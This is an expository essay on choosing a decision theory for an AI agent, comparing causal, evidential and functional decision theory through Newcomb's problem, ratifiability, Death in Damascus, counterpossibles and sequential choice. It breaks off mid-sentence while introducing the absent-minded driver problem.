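# Choosing a decision theory for an AI agent when the candidate theories do not settle on one plan

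## What a decision theory is and what it is asked to deliver

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs and desires bear on what it ought to choose. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person but possibly a firm or a computer program. Normative decision theorists look for standards that hold in any circumstances, without judging whether the agent's desires are good. The orthodox standard, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), is expected utility theory. Under this theory, an agent facing uncertainty should prefer the option with the greatest expected value, given its own beliefs and desires.

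Philosophers agree on that maxim more than on how to apply it. Since Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, they have disagreed about how to calculate the expectation when a choice is evidence about something it cannot influence. Causal, evidential and functional decision theory are three of the leading answers. All three also face some problems in which a theory permits several courses of action, permits none, or gives no verdict until someone adds a rule. Game theorists have long worked with theories that have this limitation. It also matters to developers of AI systems, because training leaves a system with some way of choosing, whether or not any theory singles out that way.

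### Decision problems and expected utility

A decision problem consists of options, states, probabilities and utilities. The options are what the agent can do. The states are the ways the world might be, exactly one of which is actual. An option and a state together determine an outcome. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and a probability measures how strongly it believes that a state is the actual one.

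The utility numbers come from preferences over gambles. Suppose someone would rather holiday in Cardiff than Bangkok, and in Bangkok than Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4. A scale from 1 to 5 would work equally well, with Bangkok at 4, because only the relative distances between utilities matter. In the problems below, dollars stand in for utility.

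This construction assumes that the agent can rank any two options. Many philosophers doubt that rationality requires this. For example, it is not obvious that everyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. An agent with gaps in its preferences may well have gaps in its choices. The gaps that matter for choosing between decision theories are harder to explain away, because they can remain even when the agent's preferences are complete and all its utilities are assigned.

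An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. These probabilities have to take account of what the option does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he should not study. Suppose that passing adds 10 to his utility, studying lowers it by 2, and the chance of passing is 0.8 if he studies and 0.3 if he doesn't. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−2) = 6, and not studying has 0.3 × 10 = 3. The student went wrong by treating the chance of passing as the same whether or not he studies.

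The calculation uses the probability of a state *if* the agent performs an act, which can be read in terms of what the act is evidence for or what it causes. Studying is both evidence of passing and a cause of it, so the student can ignore the difference. The two readings differ for a coin of unknown bias, because a toss that lands heads is evidence that the next one will too but has no influence on it.

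### Newcomb's problem and three ways of calculating

An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
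|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good the news of performing them would be. The value of an act *a* is

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o), summed over the outcomes *o*,

where P(o | a) is the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given the act. For one-boxing the sum is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. For two-boxing it is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The evidential theorist takes one box, and would do so with a much worse predictor, since the two sums cross at an accuracy of 50.05%. One limit of the formula is worth noting now: conditional probability in this sense exists only for acts that the agent gives some chance of performing, so an act it is certain to avoid has no evidential value at all.

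Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would bring about. On the version in Lewis's *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), the utility of an act is

U(a) = Σ P(K) · u(a, K), summed over the dependency hypotheses *K*.

A dependency hypothesis is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does now. Before Lewis wrote down his causal formula, Robert Stalnaker had suggested in 1972 that the weights should be probabilities of conditionals of the form "if the agent did *a*, state *s* would obtain", and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the suggestion in 1978. With chance events, these weights need not add up to one. For example, if nobody tosses a coin, it may be neither true that it would have landed heads if tossed nor true that it would have landed tails. Lewis avoided this problem by building the causal relations into the states.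 The versions agree wherever their background assumptions hold, as they do in Newcomb's problem.

The relevant hypotheses there are that the box is full and that it is empty, since nothing the agent does now can alter its contents. Let *p* be the agent's probability that it is full. One-boxing has utility $1,000,000p. Two-boxing has utility $1,001,000p + $1,000(1 − p) = $1,000,000p + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so the causal theorist takes both boxes. Evidential theorists reply that one-boxers end up richer, and causal theorists answer that the set-up rewards irrationality.

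*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) proposed a third calculation, which *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) then presented to academic philosophers. The agent treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure, and evaluates each possible output by supposing that the procedure gives that output wherever it is run. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if we imagine the first showing a different sum while both are in working order, we have to imagine the second showing it too. A good predictor has a model of the agent's procedure, so the two are related roughly as the calculators are. The box is therefore 99% likely to be full if the procedure outputs one-boxing and 99% likely to be empty if it outputs two-boxing, which again gives expected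 payoffs of $990,000 and $11,000.

Functional and evidential decision theory lead to the same choice in Newcomb's problem. They lead to different choices in a case where a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. On the standard evidential calculation, smoking is evidence that the agent has the lesion, so the agent gives up a harmless pleasure. An agent that follows causal decision theory smokes. So does one that follows functional decision theory, because the lesion does not model anyone's reasoning, and its presence does not depend on the output of the agent's decision procedure.

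The formula for functional decision theory resembles the causal one, except that the intervention is on the output of the agent's decision procedure rather than on the physical act. Applying it therefore requires knowing what depends on that output, and nobody has a general method for working that out. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) makes the same complaint more sharply, arguing that an agent can discover causal structure by experiment, but that no one can yet explain, even in principle, how it would discover the logical structure that functional decision theory requires. The dependencies are easy to guess in the standard examples, but outside them the theory is less finished than its rivals.

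### Acts and plans

In Newcomb's problem the agent chooses once and observes nothing relevant beforehand, so there is only an act to evaluate. In other problems the agent may have to choose at several points. For these one can evaluate a *plan*, which specifies what the agent does at every such point, including points it may never reach. Game theorists call this a strategy, and computer scientists call it a policy.

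The difference matters when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The predictor now fills the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 when it sees that box full. The agent may find the box full or empty and has two available acts in each case, so there are four plans. An agent that sees the million and compares acts will take both boxes, whether it calculates causally or evidentially, because the million is certain and taking both boxes adds $1,000. An agent that compares plans before seeing the boxes gets a different result. The plan of leaving the $1,000 if the box is full and taking it if the box is empty has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, compared with $11,000 for the plan of taking both boxes in either case.

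A decision theory can evaluate acts after an observation, or evaluate plans without regard to it. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that this choice is separate from the choice between evidential, causal and functional reasoning. Combining the two choices gives six theories rather than the three usually named. Functional decision theory, as they define it, evaluates plans. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer the version that evaluates plans, although the formula in their paper ranks single acts.

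### Best replies and equilibria

In a game, the outcome of an agent's choice depends on what other agents choose, much as it depends on the state in a decision problem. Suppose two friends get separated in a park and can't contact each other, so each must decide alone whether to wait at the north gate or the south gate. They want to meet, and both would rather meet at the north gate. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the friend who chooses the row.

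| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| **North** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **South** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *best reply* is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected utility against a given choice of strategies by the others. Here north is the best reply to north, and south is the best reply to south. Going to a particular gate is a *pure strategy*. A *mixed strategy*, in the sense of Nash's *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950), is a probability distribution over pure strategies. A player could carry one out by rolling a die to choose a gate. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best reply to the rest.

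The park game has three equilibria. In the first, both friends go north, and in the second, both go south. In the third, they use mixed strategies, each going north with probability 1/3. If one friend goes north with probability *q*, the other expects a payoff of 2*q* from going north and 1 − *q* from going south. These are equal when *q* is 1/3, so neither friend can gain by changing strategy. This equilibrium gives each friend an expected payoff of 2/3, which is worse than meeting at either gate.

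In *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), Nash assumed that the players act independently, without collaborating or communicating, which leaves open how they would reach an equilibrium. The encyclopedia article *Game Theory* divides equilibrium into two conditions: each player does what is best given her beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct. A player can meet the first condition on her own, but the second also depends on what the others do. Suppose two friends want to meet. If one goes north because she expects the other to go there, and the other goes south for the same reason, each has done what is best given her beliefs, but they miss each other because both beliefs are wrong.

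The idea of a best reply is also causal, since each player holds the others' strategies fixed while varying her own. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two players might get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and leaves the other with nothing. Defection is the best reply to either choice, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Lewis pointed out in 1979 that if the players are psychological twins, each faces a version of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the money in the box. Causal theorists defect, while evidential and functional theorists cooperate with their twins and get $1,000,000 each instead of $1,000, even though mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium.

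### A criterion of choice and a procedure for choosing

A decision theory can be a criterion that rational choices meet or a method that an agent follows. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, illustrates the difference with chess. Checkmate is the criterion for winning, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play badly and would do better with rules of thumb, such as keeping the queen back early in the game. Similarly, an agent could always satisfy a criterion of rational choice without having heard of it, and could fail to satisfy it by trying to apply it directly.

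Academic philosophers mostly offer causal and evidential decision theory as criteria of rational choice. Yudkowsky and Soares describe their formulas both as constraints on how an agent should think about hypothetical choices and as step-by-step algorithms that a programmer could write into a machine. MacAskill objects that much of their case for functional decision theory concerns how well agents fare by running it. He argues that this makes it an answer about procedures, and that treating it as a rival to the two criteria is a confusion. The objection does not refute the theory, but it does show that the correct theory may not be the one an agent should run. For example, a causal decision theorist can consistently hold that two-boxing is the rational act and that anyone who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor should first develop a disposition to one-box.

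An AI developer builds or trains a procedure. The choice of procedure could matter more for software than for people because, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, humans rarely meet exact copies of themselves or near-perfect predictors, whereas other agents can duplicate or inspect a program's source code or a model's weights. MacAskill expects the best procedure to be far messier than any of the three theories, and to depend on particular facts about the world and on how much computation the agent can afford. He is surely right that nobody could run the full calculations at every moment. But a developer who prefers one messy procedure to another is still applying some standard, and a criterion of rational choice could serve as that standard.

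A theory is *definite* if it singles out one plan in every problem it covers, except where two plans are exactly tied. Each of the three theories tells the agent to maximise something, but that alone does not make it definite, because the result can depend on what goes into the formula. In Newcomb's problem the causal answer is the same for every value of *p*. In other problems it depends on *p*, and *p* may move as the agent leans towards one act or another. For this reason some theorists also require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still comes out best supposing the agent makes it. Equilibrium reasoning can also leave the plan open, since two friends who know only that they should play an equilibrium do not yet know which gate to walk to. If none of the candidate theories fixes one plan in every problem, what does someone choose when they choose a theory?

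## Five ways a theory can leave the choice open

A decision theory divides the plans available in a problem into those it permits and those it forbids. A theory is *definite* if it permits exactly one plan in every problem, except when plans tie exactly. It is *non-definite* if, in at least one problem, it permits several plans that do not tie, permits none, or fails to divide the plans at all. Most examples in this section involve a single choice with nothing to observe beforehand, so a plan is just one act.

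Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* distinguishes two interpretations of a theory that permits several options. On the strong interpretation, the permitted options are equally good and the agent should be equally happy with any of them. On the weak interpretation, they are only the options left after others have been ruled out. For example, a vegetarian who rules out the meat dishes on a menu need not think the remaining dishes are equally good.

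### Exact ties and incomparable options

Suppose someone is offered a choice between two identical ten-dollar notes. Any theory that requires maximising expected utility permits either choice, because the notes are equally good. Ties like this arise under every such theory, which is why the definition makes an exception for them. A small improvement to one option breaks the tie, so if one note came with an extra cent, she should take that one.

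Other options are hard to rank because the agent lacks precise probabilities for their outcomes. Suppose one bet pays £10 if a fair die lands on an even number, and another pays £10 if a coin of unknown bias lands heads. The die bet has an expected value of £5. If the agent has no view about the coin's bias, the coin bet could be worth anything from nothing to £10. Bradley represents such an agent's beliefs by a set of probability functions, which he compares to a committee. Some members rank the coin bet higher, and others the die bet. If the prize on the die bet rises to £10.10, the bet is worth £5.05. Every member prefers this to the original die bet, but some still prefer the coin bet.

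The small-improvement test can show that two options are not tied. A slight improvement to one of two tied options makes it the better one, so if the choice stays open after the improvement, the options were not tied. The test also applies to gaps in preferences. For example, an agent may be unable to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, and may still be unable to compare the outcomes when a third person learns to read.

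The options a theory permits in such a case depend on its rule. If the rule excludes an option only when the whole committee prefers some alternative, the agent may take either bet. A stricter rule, which Bradley traces to Henry Kyburg, permits an option only if its lowest expected value is at least as high as the highest expected value of every other option. This rule permits neither bet, because the die bet's expected value is £5, while the coin bet's can be as low as zero or as high as £10.

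### Several ratifiable options

In the *predictor coordination problem*, an agent chooses between A and B after a predictor has made her forecast. She is right 90% of the time, whichever option the agent chooses. A pays 10 if she forecast A and nothing if she forecast B. B pays 7 either way.

| | Predictor forecast A | Predictor forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose A** | 10 | 0 |
| **Choose B** | 7 | 7 |

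An evidential theorist chooses A, which has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, compared with 7 for B. A functional theorist gets the same figures if the predictor works by modelling the agent's decision procedure.

The causal answer depends on *p*, the agent's present probability that the predictor forecast A. The agent can't change the forecast now, so A is worth 10*p* and B is worth 7. Orthodox causal theory selects A if *p* is above 0.7 and B if it is below. The problem specifies the predictor's accuracy but not *p*, which depends on what the agent expects itself to do. If the agent gives probability *q* to choosing A, then *p* = 0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) = 0.1 + 0.8*q*, which exceeds 0.7 only when *q* exceeds 0.75. So an agent that is 90% sure it will choose A should choose A, while one with the same information about the predictor that thinks the two options equally likely should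 choose B. The theory gives one answer for each state of belief, but the agent's beliefs about its own choice may still be changing as it deliberates.

A causal theorist can try to remove this dependence by asking how each option looks on the supposition that the agent chooses it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, writes the expected utility of an option *b*, on the supposition that the agent chooses *a*, as

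U(b | a) = Σ P(K | a) · u(b, K), summed over the states *K*,

where the states are outside the agent's influence. An option *a* is *ratifiable* if it still comes out best in this calculation, so that U(a | a) is at least as great as U(b | a) for every alternative *b*.

Both options in the predictor coordination problem are ratifiable. If the agent chooses A, the chance that the predictor forecast A is 0.9, so A is worth 9 and B is worth 7. If it chooses B, that chance is 0.1, so A is worth 1 and B is worth 7. Both options remain ratifiable if B's payoff rises to 7.1, and indeed for any payoff to B between 1 and 9, so by the small-improvement test A and B are not tied. The agent also has enough information to rank them, because the ranking is clear whichever option it supposes it will choose. The choice stays open because each option is best given the beliefs the agent would have if it chose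 that option.

Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability in 1983, in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*. His evidential theory was meant to do without causal notions, but Newcomb's problem convinced him that the act with the highest evidential value is not always the one to choose. Requiring ratifiability rules out one-boxing and allows two-boxing. If the agent decides to take only the opaque box, the box is 99% likely to be full, so taking it alone is worth $990,000 and taking both would be worth $991,000. One-boxing is therefore not ratifiable. If the agent decides to take both boxes, that is worth $11,000 and taking only the opaque box would be worth $10,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable. Jeffrey hoped to reach such verdicts without causal notions, but Skyrms points out that a precise definition of ratifiability requires identifying states that the acts do not influence, which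 is a causal judgement.

Causal theorists had another reason to adopt the idea. Schwarz's *Back to ratificationism?* illustrates it with a black box and a white box, of which the agent may open one. A nearly perfect predictor has filled both. If she predicted black, she put $1,000,000 in the white box and $2 in the black box. If she predicted white, she put $1 in the white box and $1,000 in the black box. An agent that thinks it is equally likely to open either box values the white box at $500,000.50 and the black box at $501. But if it decides on white, it learns that the white box almost certainly contains $1 and the black box $1,000. If it still acted on the first calculation, it would be ignoring the evidence its decision provides. In the early 1980s, many causal theorists responded by requiring a choice to be ratifiable, which rules out opening the white box.

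When more than one option meets the requirement, as in the predictor coordination problem, theorists can add a *picking rule* to select among the options the theory leaves open. Schwarz mentions two such rules. One selects the ratifiable option with the highest expected utility on the agent's present beliefs, which brings back the threshold of 0.7. The other selects the ratifiable option that is worth most assuming the agent chooses it, which is A, by 9 to 7. When *p* is below 0.7, the two rules select different options. The definition of ratifiability gives no reason to prefer either rule, and some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson, argue that the correct theory should leave such choices open.

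### No ratifiable option

Opening the black box is not ratifiable either, because an agent that settles on black has strong evidence that there is a million dollars in the white box. The best-known problem that has this structure is *Death in Damascus*, which Gibbard and Harper published in 1978. A man can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo. Death has predicted where he will be and is waiting for him there. Dying has utility −10 and surviving has utility 0.

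| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| **Go to Aleppo** | −10 | 0 |
| **Stay in Damascus** | 0 | −10 |

Whether the man goes to Aleppo or stays in Damascus, he would have done better in the other city. If Death never errs, an evidential theorist values both options at −10, so they tie, and a small fare for the journey would be a reason to stay. A functional theorist reasons similarly, because she supposes that Death's forecast changes with the man's decision. A causal theorist who requires a choice to be ratifiable can permit neither option, with or without the fare.

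Skyrms shows that such problems also limit what an agent can know about itself. He proves that an agent that is certain it will maximise expected utility, and knows how it would break any tie, must be certain of choosing a ratifiable option. In his example, a "mean demon" penalises the agent by 50 or by 100 for making the choice the demon predicted. No option is ratifiable, so no agent can consistently be certain that it will maximise and also know how it would break a tie. An agent that does not know how it would break a tie can still be certain that it will maximise, but only if it gives probability 2/3 to the state with the penalty of 50 and 1/3 to the state with the penalty of 100, which makes the two acts equally good.

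Perhaps, then, a rational agent in Damascus should remain undecided. On Skyrms's model of deliberation, the value of being undecided is the average of the options' values, weighted by how strongly the agent inclines to each. If the agent is evenly inclined towards the two cities, being undecided is worth −5. On the agent's present beliefs each city is also worth −5, so there is no reason to lean further towards either. Schwarz's *Back to ratificationism?* suggests counting such states among the options. This would supply a ratifiable option where there was none. It would also help where the only ratifiable act is a bad one. Suppose that the agent with the two boxes may instead open neither and receive one cent, and that the predictor leaves both boxes empty if she foresees this. Opening neither is then the only ratifiable act, although an agent that opens a box can expect at least a dollar.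 A suitable state of indecision between the boxes would also be ratifiable, and would be better than opening neither.

Schwarz's *Decision problems without equilibria* shows that the remedy depends on how indecision gets its value. Suppose Death can foresee where the man will end up even if he never makes up his mind. Remaining undecided then means certain death, with a value of −10 rather than −5. But the man does not know which city he will end up in, so each city seems to offer a 50% chance of survival. Both are better than staying undecided, but neither is ratifiable once he chooses it. In another variant, Death is always right about how indecision ends but only 60% accurate about firm decisions. A firm decision gives the man a 40% chance of surviving, compared with none if he stays undecided. Yet whichever city he chooses, he will think that the other would have given him a 60% chance.

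A commenter on Schwarz's post objects to treating indecision as an option. If indecision is added to the table as a third row, with a value of −10 wherever Death is, deliberation has an equilibrium in which indecision has probability zero and each city has probability one half. But an agent in that equilibrium is undecided, so the theory appears to require the state it forbids. Schwarz agrees that indecision is not a further option, but maintains that it can still be a solution to a decision problem, in which case its value must reflect anything a predictor does in response to it.

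Schwarz considers several responses to problems without an equilibrium. A theorist could say that the agent faces a dilemma in which every option is forbidden, or restrict the theory to problems that have equilibria, so that it neither permits nor forbids anything in the others. She could also say that it is indeterminate what the agent may do, or look for a backup rule. Schwarz is tempted to allow a firm decision for either city when indecision would be fatal, but he is unsure how far to relax the equilibrium requirement. A theorist who allows unratifiable choices here needs a reason to forbid them when a ratifiable option exists but is much worse.

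### A notion that needs more specification

Functional decision theory can also leave a choice open because no general method exists for working out what depends on the output of the agent's procedure. If the procedure is a mathematical function that returns A for a given input, it is logically impossible for it to return B, just as it is impossible for 6288 + 1048 not to be 7336. Philosophers call a conditional that begins from an impossible supposition a *counterpossible*. Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that the theory needs an account of these conditionals and that its proponents admit they lack a satisfactory one.

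*Contaminated Worlds Theory* shows that even the arithmetical example can be interpreted in several ways. If the sum fails and the rest of arithmetic is unchanged, we can subtract the same numbers from both sides and conclude that 0 is not equal to 0. Alternatively, addition might work normally except for this one pair of numbers, or the numeral "1048" might stand for some other number. These suppositions have different consequences elsewhere. A functional theorist faces a similar choice when she imagines a decision procedure giving a different output.

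Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* raises three difficulties with supposing that a decision procedure gives an output that it mathematically cannot give. First, everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If we reason as mathematicians do in a proof by contradiction, supposing that a one-boxing procedure two-boxes in Newcomb's problem implies that the second box is both empty and full. Second, an agent that remains certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out no longer has coherent probabilities. Third, if we suppose a different output in one problem, we need to know whether the procedure's outputs in other problems stay the same. If they change, the agent might choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in an unrelated problem.

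Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. An agent also only needs to answer limited questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would differ if the agent's procedure gave another output. They also consider letting the agent ask what would happen if it used a different procedure, which is an ordinary possibility. This doesn't help, because the predictor has modelled the agent's actual procedure. The agent would also have to imagine the forecast changing, which again requires an account of what depends on its procedure's output.

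MacAskill objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there is no real fact of the matter about whether a physical process implements a particular algorithm. His example is a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign on every answer we would write without one and omits it where we would include it. Whether it runs the same algorithm as ours depends on how we read the sign. In the predictor coordination problem, functional decision theory gives a clear answer if the predictor runs a copy of the agent's program. It also gives one if she goes by the agent's nationality, since that does not depend on the program's output, and the calculation then reduces to comparing 10*p* with 7. But if she relies on a general impression of the agent's character, someone has to decide how much of her forecast varies with the program's output before the formula gives any number for A.

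A pragmatic variant of the theory avoids impossible suppositions. The agent first works out the causal answer and treats it as the default. It then looks for processes that match its own decision-making, using ordinary methods such as inspecting code or testing a claimed predictor on varied cases. It departs from the default only if it expects to gain, after allowing for the chance that a match is not real. Suppose *p* is 0.5 in the predictor coordination problem, so that the default is B, and let *m* be the probability that the predictor really tracks the agent's procedure. A is then worth 9*m* + 5(1 − *m*), which exceeds 7 when *m* is above one half. Under this approach, the foreign calculator matches ours because a simple rule translates between their answers. The agent's choice still depends on *m* and on the matches it finds, so two agents with different abilities to search for matches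 may legitimately choose differently.

Disambiguative decision theory is a more formal attempt. The agent starts with a belief that leaves its own plan ambiguous, and evaluates each plan by making that part of the belief specific. This requires less than a full account of what depends logically on the agent's output. If the same problem repeats often enough, the theory gives the same answers as functional decision theory in a large class of cases. This agreement can fail when the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero. For example, suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the predictor never errs. An agent that plans to take both boxes even if it sees the second one full will never see it full, because the predictor leaves it empty in response to that plan. Disambiguative decision theory is then indifferent between taking both boxes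 and leaving the $1,000. If the predictor has a small chance of filling the box by mistake and the problem repeats often enough, the theory recommends leaving the $1,000, as functional decision theory does.

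## Why a rule for single acts does not fix a plan

A ranking of acts is also a ranking of plans only when the agent makes a single choice. When it makes several, the value of the first act depends on what the agent does later, and its later acts may be evidence about the situation it is in. So a theorist with a formula for single acts must still decide what the agent should assume about its other choices, and whether the agent should choose acts or plans.

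### From one act to a sequence

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, consider an agent that alternates between acting and observing. The world has a hidden state, such as the contents of a box or the presence of a disease, which may influence both the agent's acts and its observations. Each observation has a utility, and the agent cares about the total over a fixed lifetime. Suppose that the agent has the history *h* of past acts and observations, does *a* now, and will follow the plan π afterwards. One evidential value for this is

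V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a) · [u(e) + V(h, a, e)], summed over the next observations *e*,

where V(h, a, e) is the value of continuing with π after observing *e*. Everitt and colleagues call this *action-evidential* decision theory, because the agent treats only its next act as new evidence. *Policy-evidential* decision theory replaces P(e | h, a) with P(e | h, a, π), so the agent also treats its planned later acts as evidence. The two versions agree whenever there is only one choice to make, so the one-shot formula gives an evidential theorist no reason to prefer either.

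They can disagree about whether to see a doctor. In one example, an agent has a 50% chance of carrying a parasite that causes illness and also makes its hosts fond of cats. A doctor can remove the parasite, but the agent loses 4 units of utility. Without the doctor, a healthy agent always meets a kitten. An infected agent has an 80% chance of falling ill immediately and losing 10 units, and otherwise meets the kitten before falling ill. Petting the kitten adds 1 unit. Infected agents pet it 80% of the time, and healthy agents 20% of the time. Not petting is such good evidence of health that an evidential agent of either kind would not pet the kitten.

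An action-evidential agent that skips the doctor expects to fall ill straight away with probability 2/5. If it meets a kitten and does not pet it, the chance that it has the parasite is only 1/21. Skipping the doctor is therefore worth −10 × (2/5 + 3/5 × 1/21) = −30/7, or about −4.3. Seeing the doctor is worth −4, so the agent goes. A policy-evidential agent counts its plan not to pet any kitten as evidence, before it meets one, that it does not have the parasite. This lowers its estimated chance of falling ill straight away to 10/31 and raises the value of skipping the doctor to −110/31, or about −3.5, so it does not go.

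The second result depends on the assumption that an agent that has already fallen ill still makes an idle second choice, which matches the plan half the time. Without that choice, an agent that fell ill before meeting a kitten could not break the plan. Following the plan would then be slight evidence of infection, with a probability of 21/41, and the policy-evidential agent would see the doctor too. An analysis that treats a plan as evidence therefore has to define carefully what counts as following it.

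For causal theory, Everitt and colleagues replace the conditional probability with the probability of *e* if the agent intervenes to do *a*. An intervention gives no evidence about the hidden state, and later interventions cannot influence earlier observations. Everitt and colleagues prove that, as a result, intervening on the whole plan gives the same probabilities for the next observation as intervening on the next act alone. Causal theory therefore has only one natural extension.

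A causal theorist still has to decide which uncertainties belong in the hidden state. A modeller can merge all the hidden states into one and treat the remaining uncertainty as chance, without changing the probabilities of any acts or observations. This leaves the evidential values unchanged but makes the causal values equal to the action-evidential ones. Everitt and colleagues consider the choice between these models an open question.

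### Choosing a plan and carrying it out

An agent facing a sequence of decisions can choose a complete plan at the start, treating the plan as a single option. It can make a new choice at each point while predicting its later choices, which philosophers call sophisticated choice. Or it can adopt a plan and keep to it even when another act later looks better, which they call resolute choice.

These approaches lead to different results in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* discusses. A billionaire will pay someone a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If she compares complete plans, intending to drink and then drinking is much better than doing neither. But if she chooses afresh in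 the afternoon, the money has either arrived or not, and drinking would only make her ill. Because she foresees this, she cannot form the intention at midnight, so she gets nothing. Someone who can keep to a plan forms the intention, receives the money and drinks the toxin.

Everitt and colleagues require a plan to remain the best at every later point, which amounts to choosing again at each point. They apply this to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. The plan to take only the opaque box, whatever it contains, has a policy-evidential value of $990,000 whether or not the agent looks first. But, as with transparent boxes, an agent that has seen the contents will take both. The agent avoids looking because it cannot rely on itself to take only the opaque box afterward.

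A causal agent can benefit from restricting its own later choices. In another version, it can pay $300,000 before the prediction for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. With the contract, the agent takes one box, the predictor expects this, and the agent ends up with $700,000. If the agent thinks that, without the contract, the box is equally likely to be full or empty, it expects $501,000 from refusing the contract and taking both boxes, so it signs.

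Control over a whole plan can also be a disadvantage. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* describes a problem with two boxes. The first is empty, and the second contains $100 if a predictor has forecast that the agent will take only the second box. The agent may take one box, take both, or let a coin decide. The predictor foresees this choice infallibly but cannot foresee how the coin will land. Before learning what is in the second box, the agent must bet on whether the predictor correctly forecast the number of boxes it took. A bet that the forecast was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The table gives the expected payoffs.

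| Plan | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet on success | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet on failure | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet on success | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet on failure | $175 | −$25 |
| Toss coin, bet on success | $75 | −$25 |
| Toss coin, bet on failure | $125 | $25 |

An agent that chooses a complete plan can settle only on the plan in the last row. If it settled on taking one box and betting on success, for example, it would expect $125 but would see that taking both boxes and betting on failure would pay $175. Tossing the coin makes the two forecasts equally likely. With those odds, the plan in the last row is worth $75, and no other plan is worth more.

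An agent that makes the two choices separately expects to bet on success whether it takes one box or both. Taking one box is then ratifiable and worth $125, more than any other ratifiable option. So a causal theorist will take one box and bet on success if she picks the ratifiable option worth most on the supposition that she chooses it. She would not carry out the only plan she could rationally choose in advance, and she expects $50 more when she cannot choose the whole plan. Schwarz explains that being able to choose the whole plan is bad news about what the predictor has put in the box.

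The same picking rule can also forbid finishing a plan the agent has begun. In Schwarz's second case, an agent may press one button and then another. If an infallible predictor foresaw that the agent would press only the first, pressing neither pays $15 and anything else pays $12. After any other forecast, pressing both pays $10 and anything else pays nothing. Pressing both is the only ratifiable plan. But once the agent has pressed the first button, stopping there is also ratifiable and is worth $12 rather than $10, so under this rule the agent should stop. A causal theory that permits every ratifiable option allows the agent to finish the plan. Whether an agent can carry out a plan therefore depends on its picking rule as well as on how it calculates expected utility.

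Schwarz shows that, under the permissive theory, an agent can carry out a ratifiable plan if it knows what it would choose later after each act available now. This result also requires an assumption about supposing acts the agent is certain to perform. The agent may lack the knowledge it needs when a theory leaves the later choice open. Suppose it can take a sure payment of 8 or face the predictor coordination problem. If it would choose A there, facing the problem is worth 9, so it should decline the payment. If it would choose B, facing the problem is worth 7, so it should take the payment. A theory that permits both A and B therefore leaves the earlier choice unsettled too, and a series of permitted choices may even add up to a sure loss.

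### The absent-minded driver

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the absent-minded driver in 1997. Unlike the agents so far, he does not know which choice he is facing. He needs to take the second of two exits to get home. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one, he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and never exiting is worth 1.

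Since he cannot tell the exits apart, his plan has to give the same probability *p* of driving on at each. He takes the first exit with probability 1 − *p*, takes the second with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and never exits with probability *p*². The plan is therefore worth

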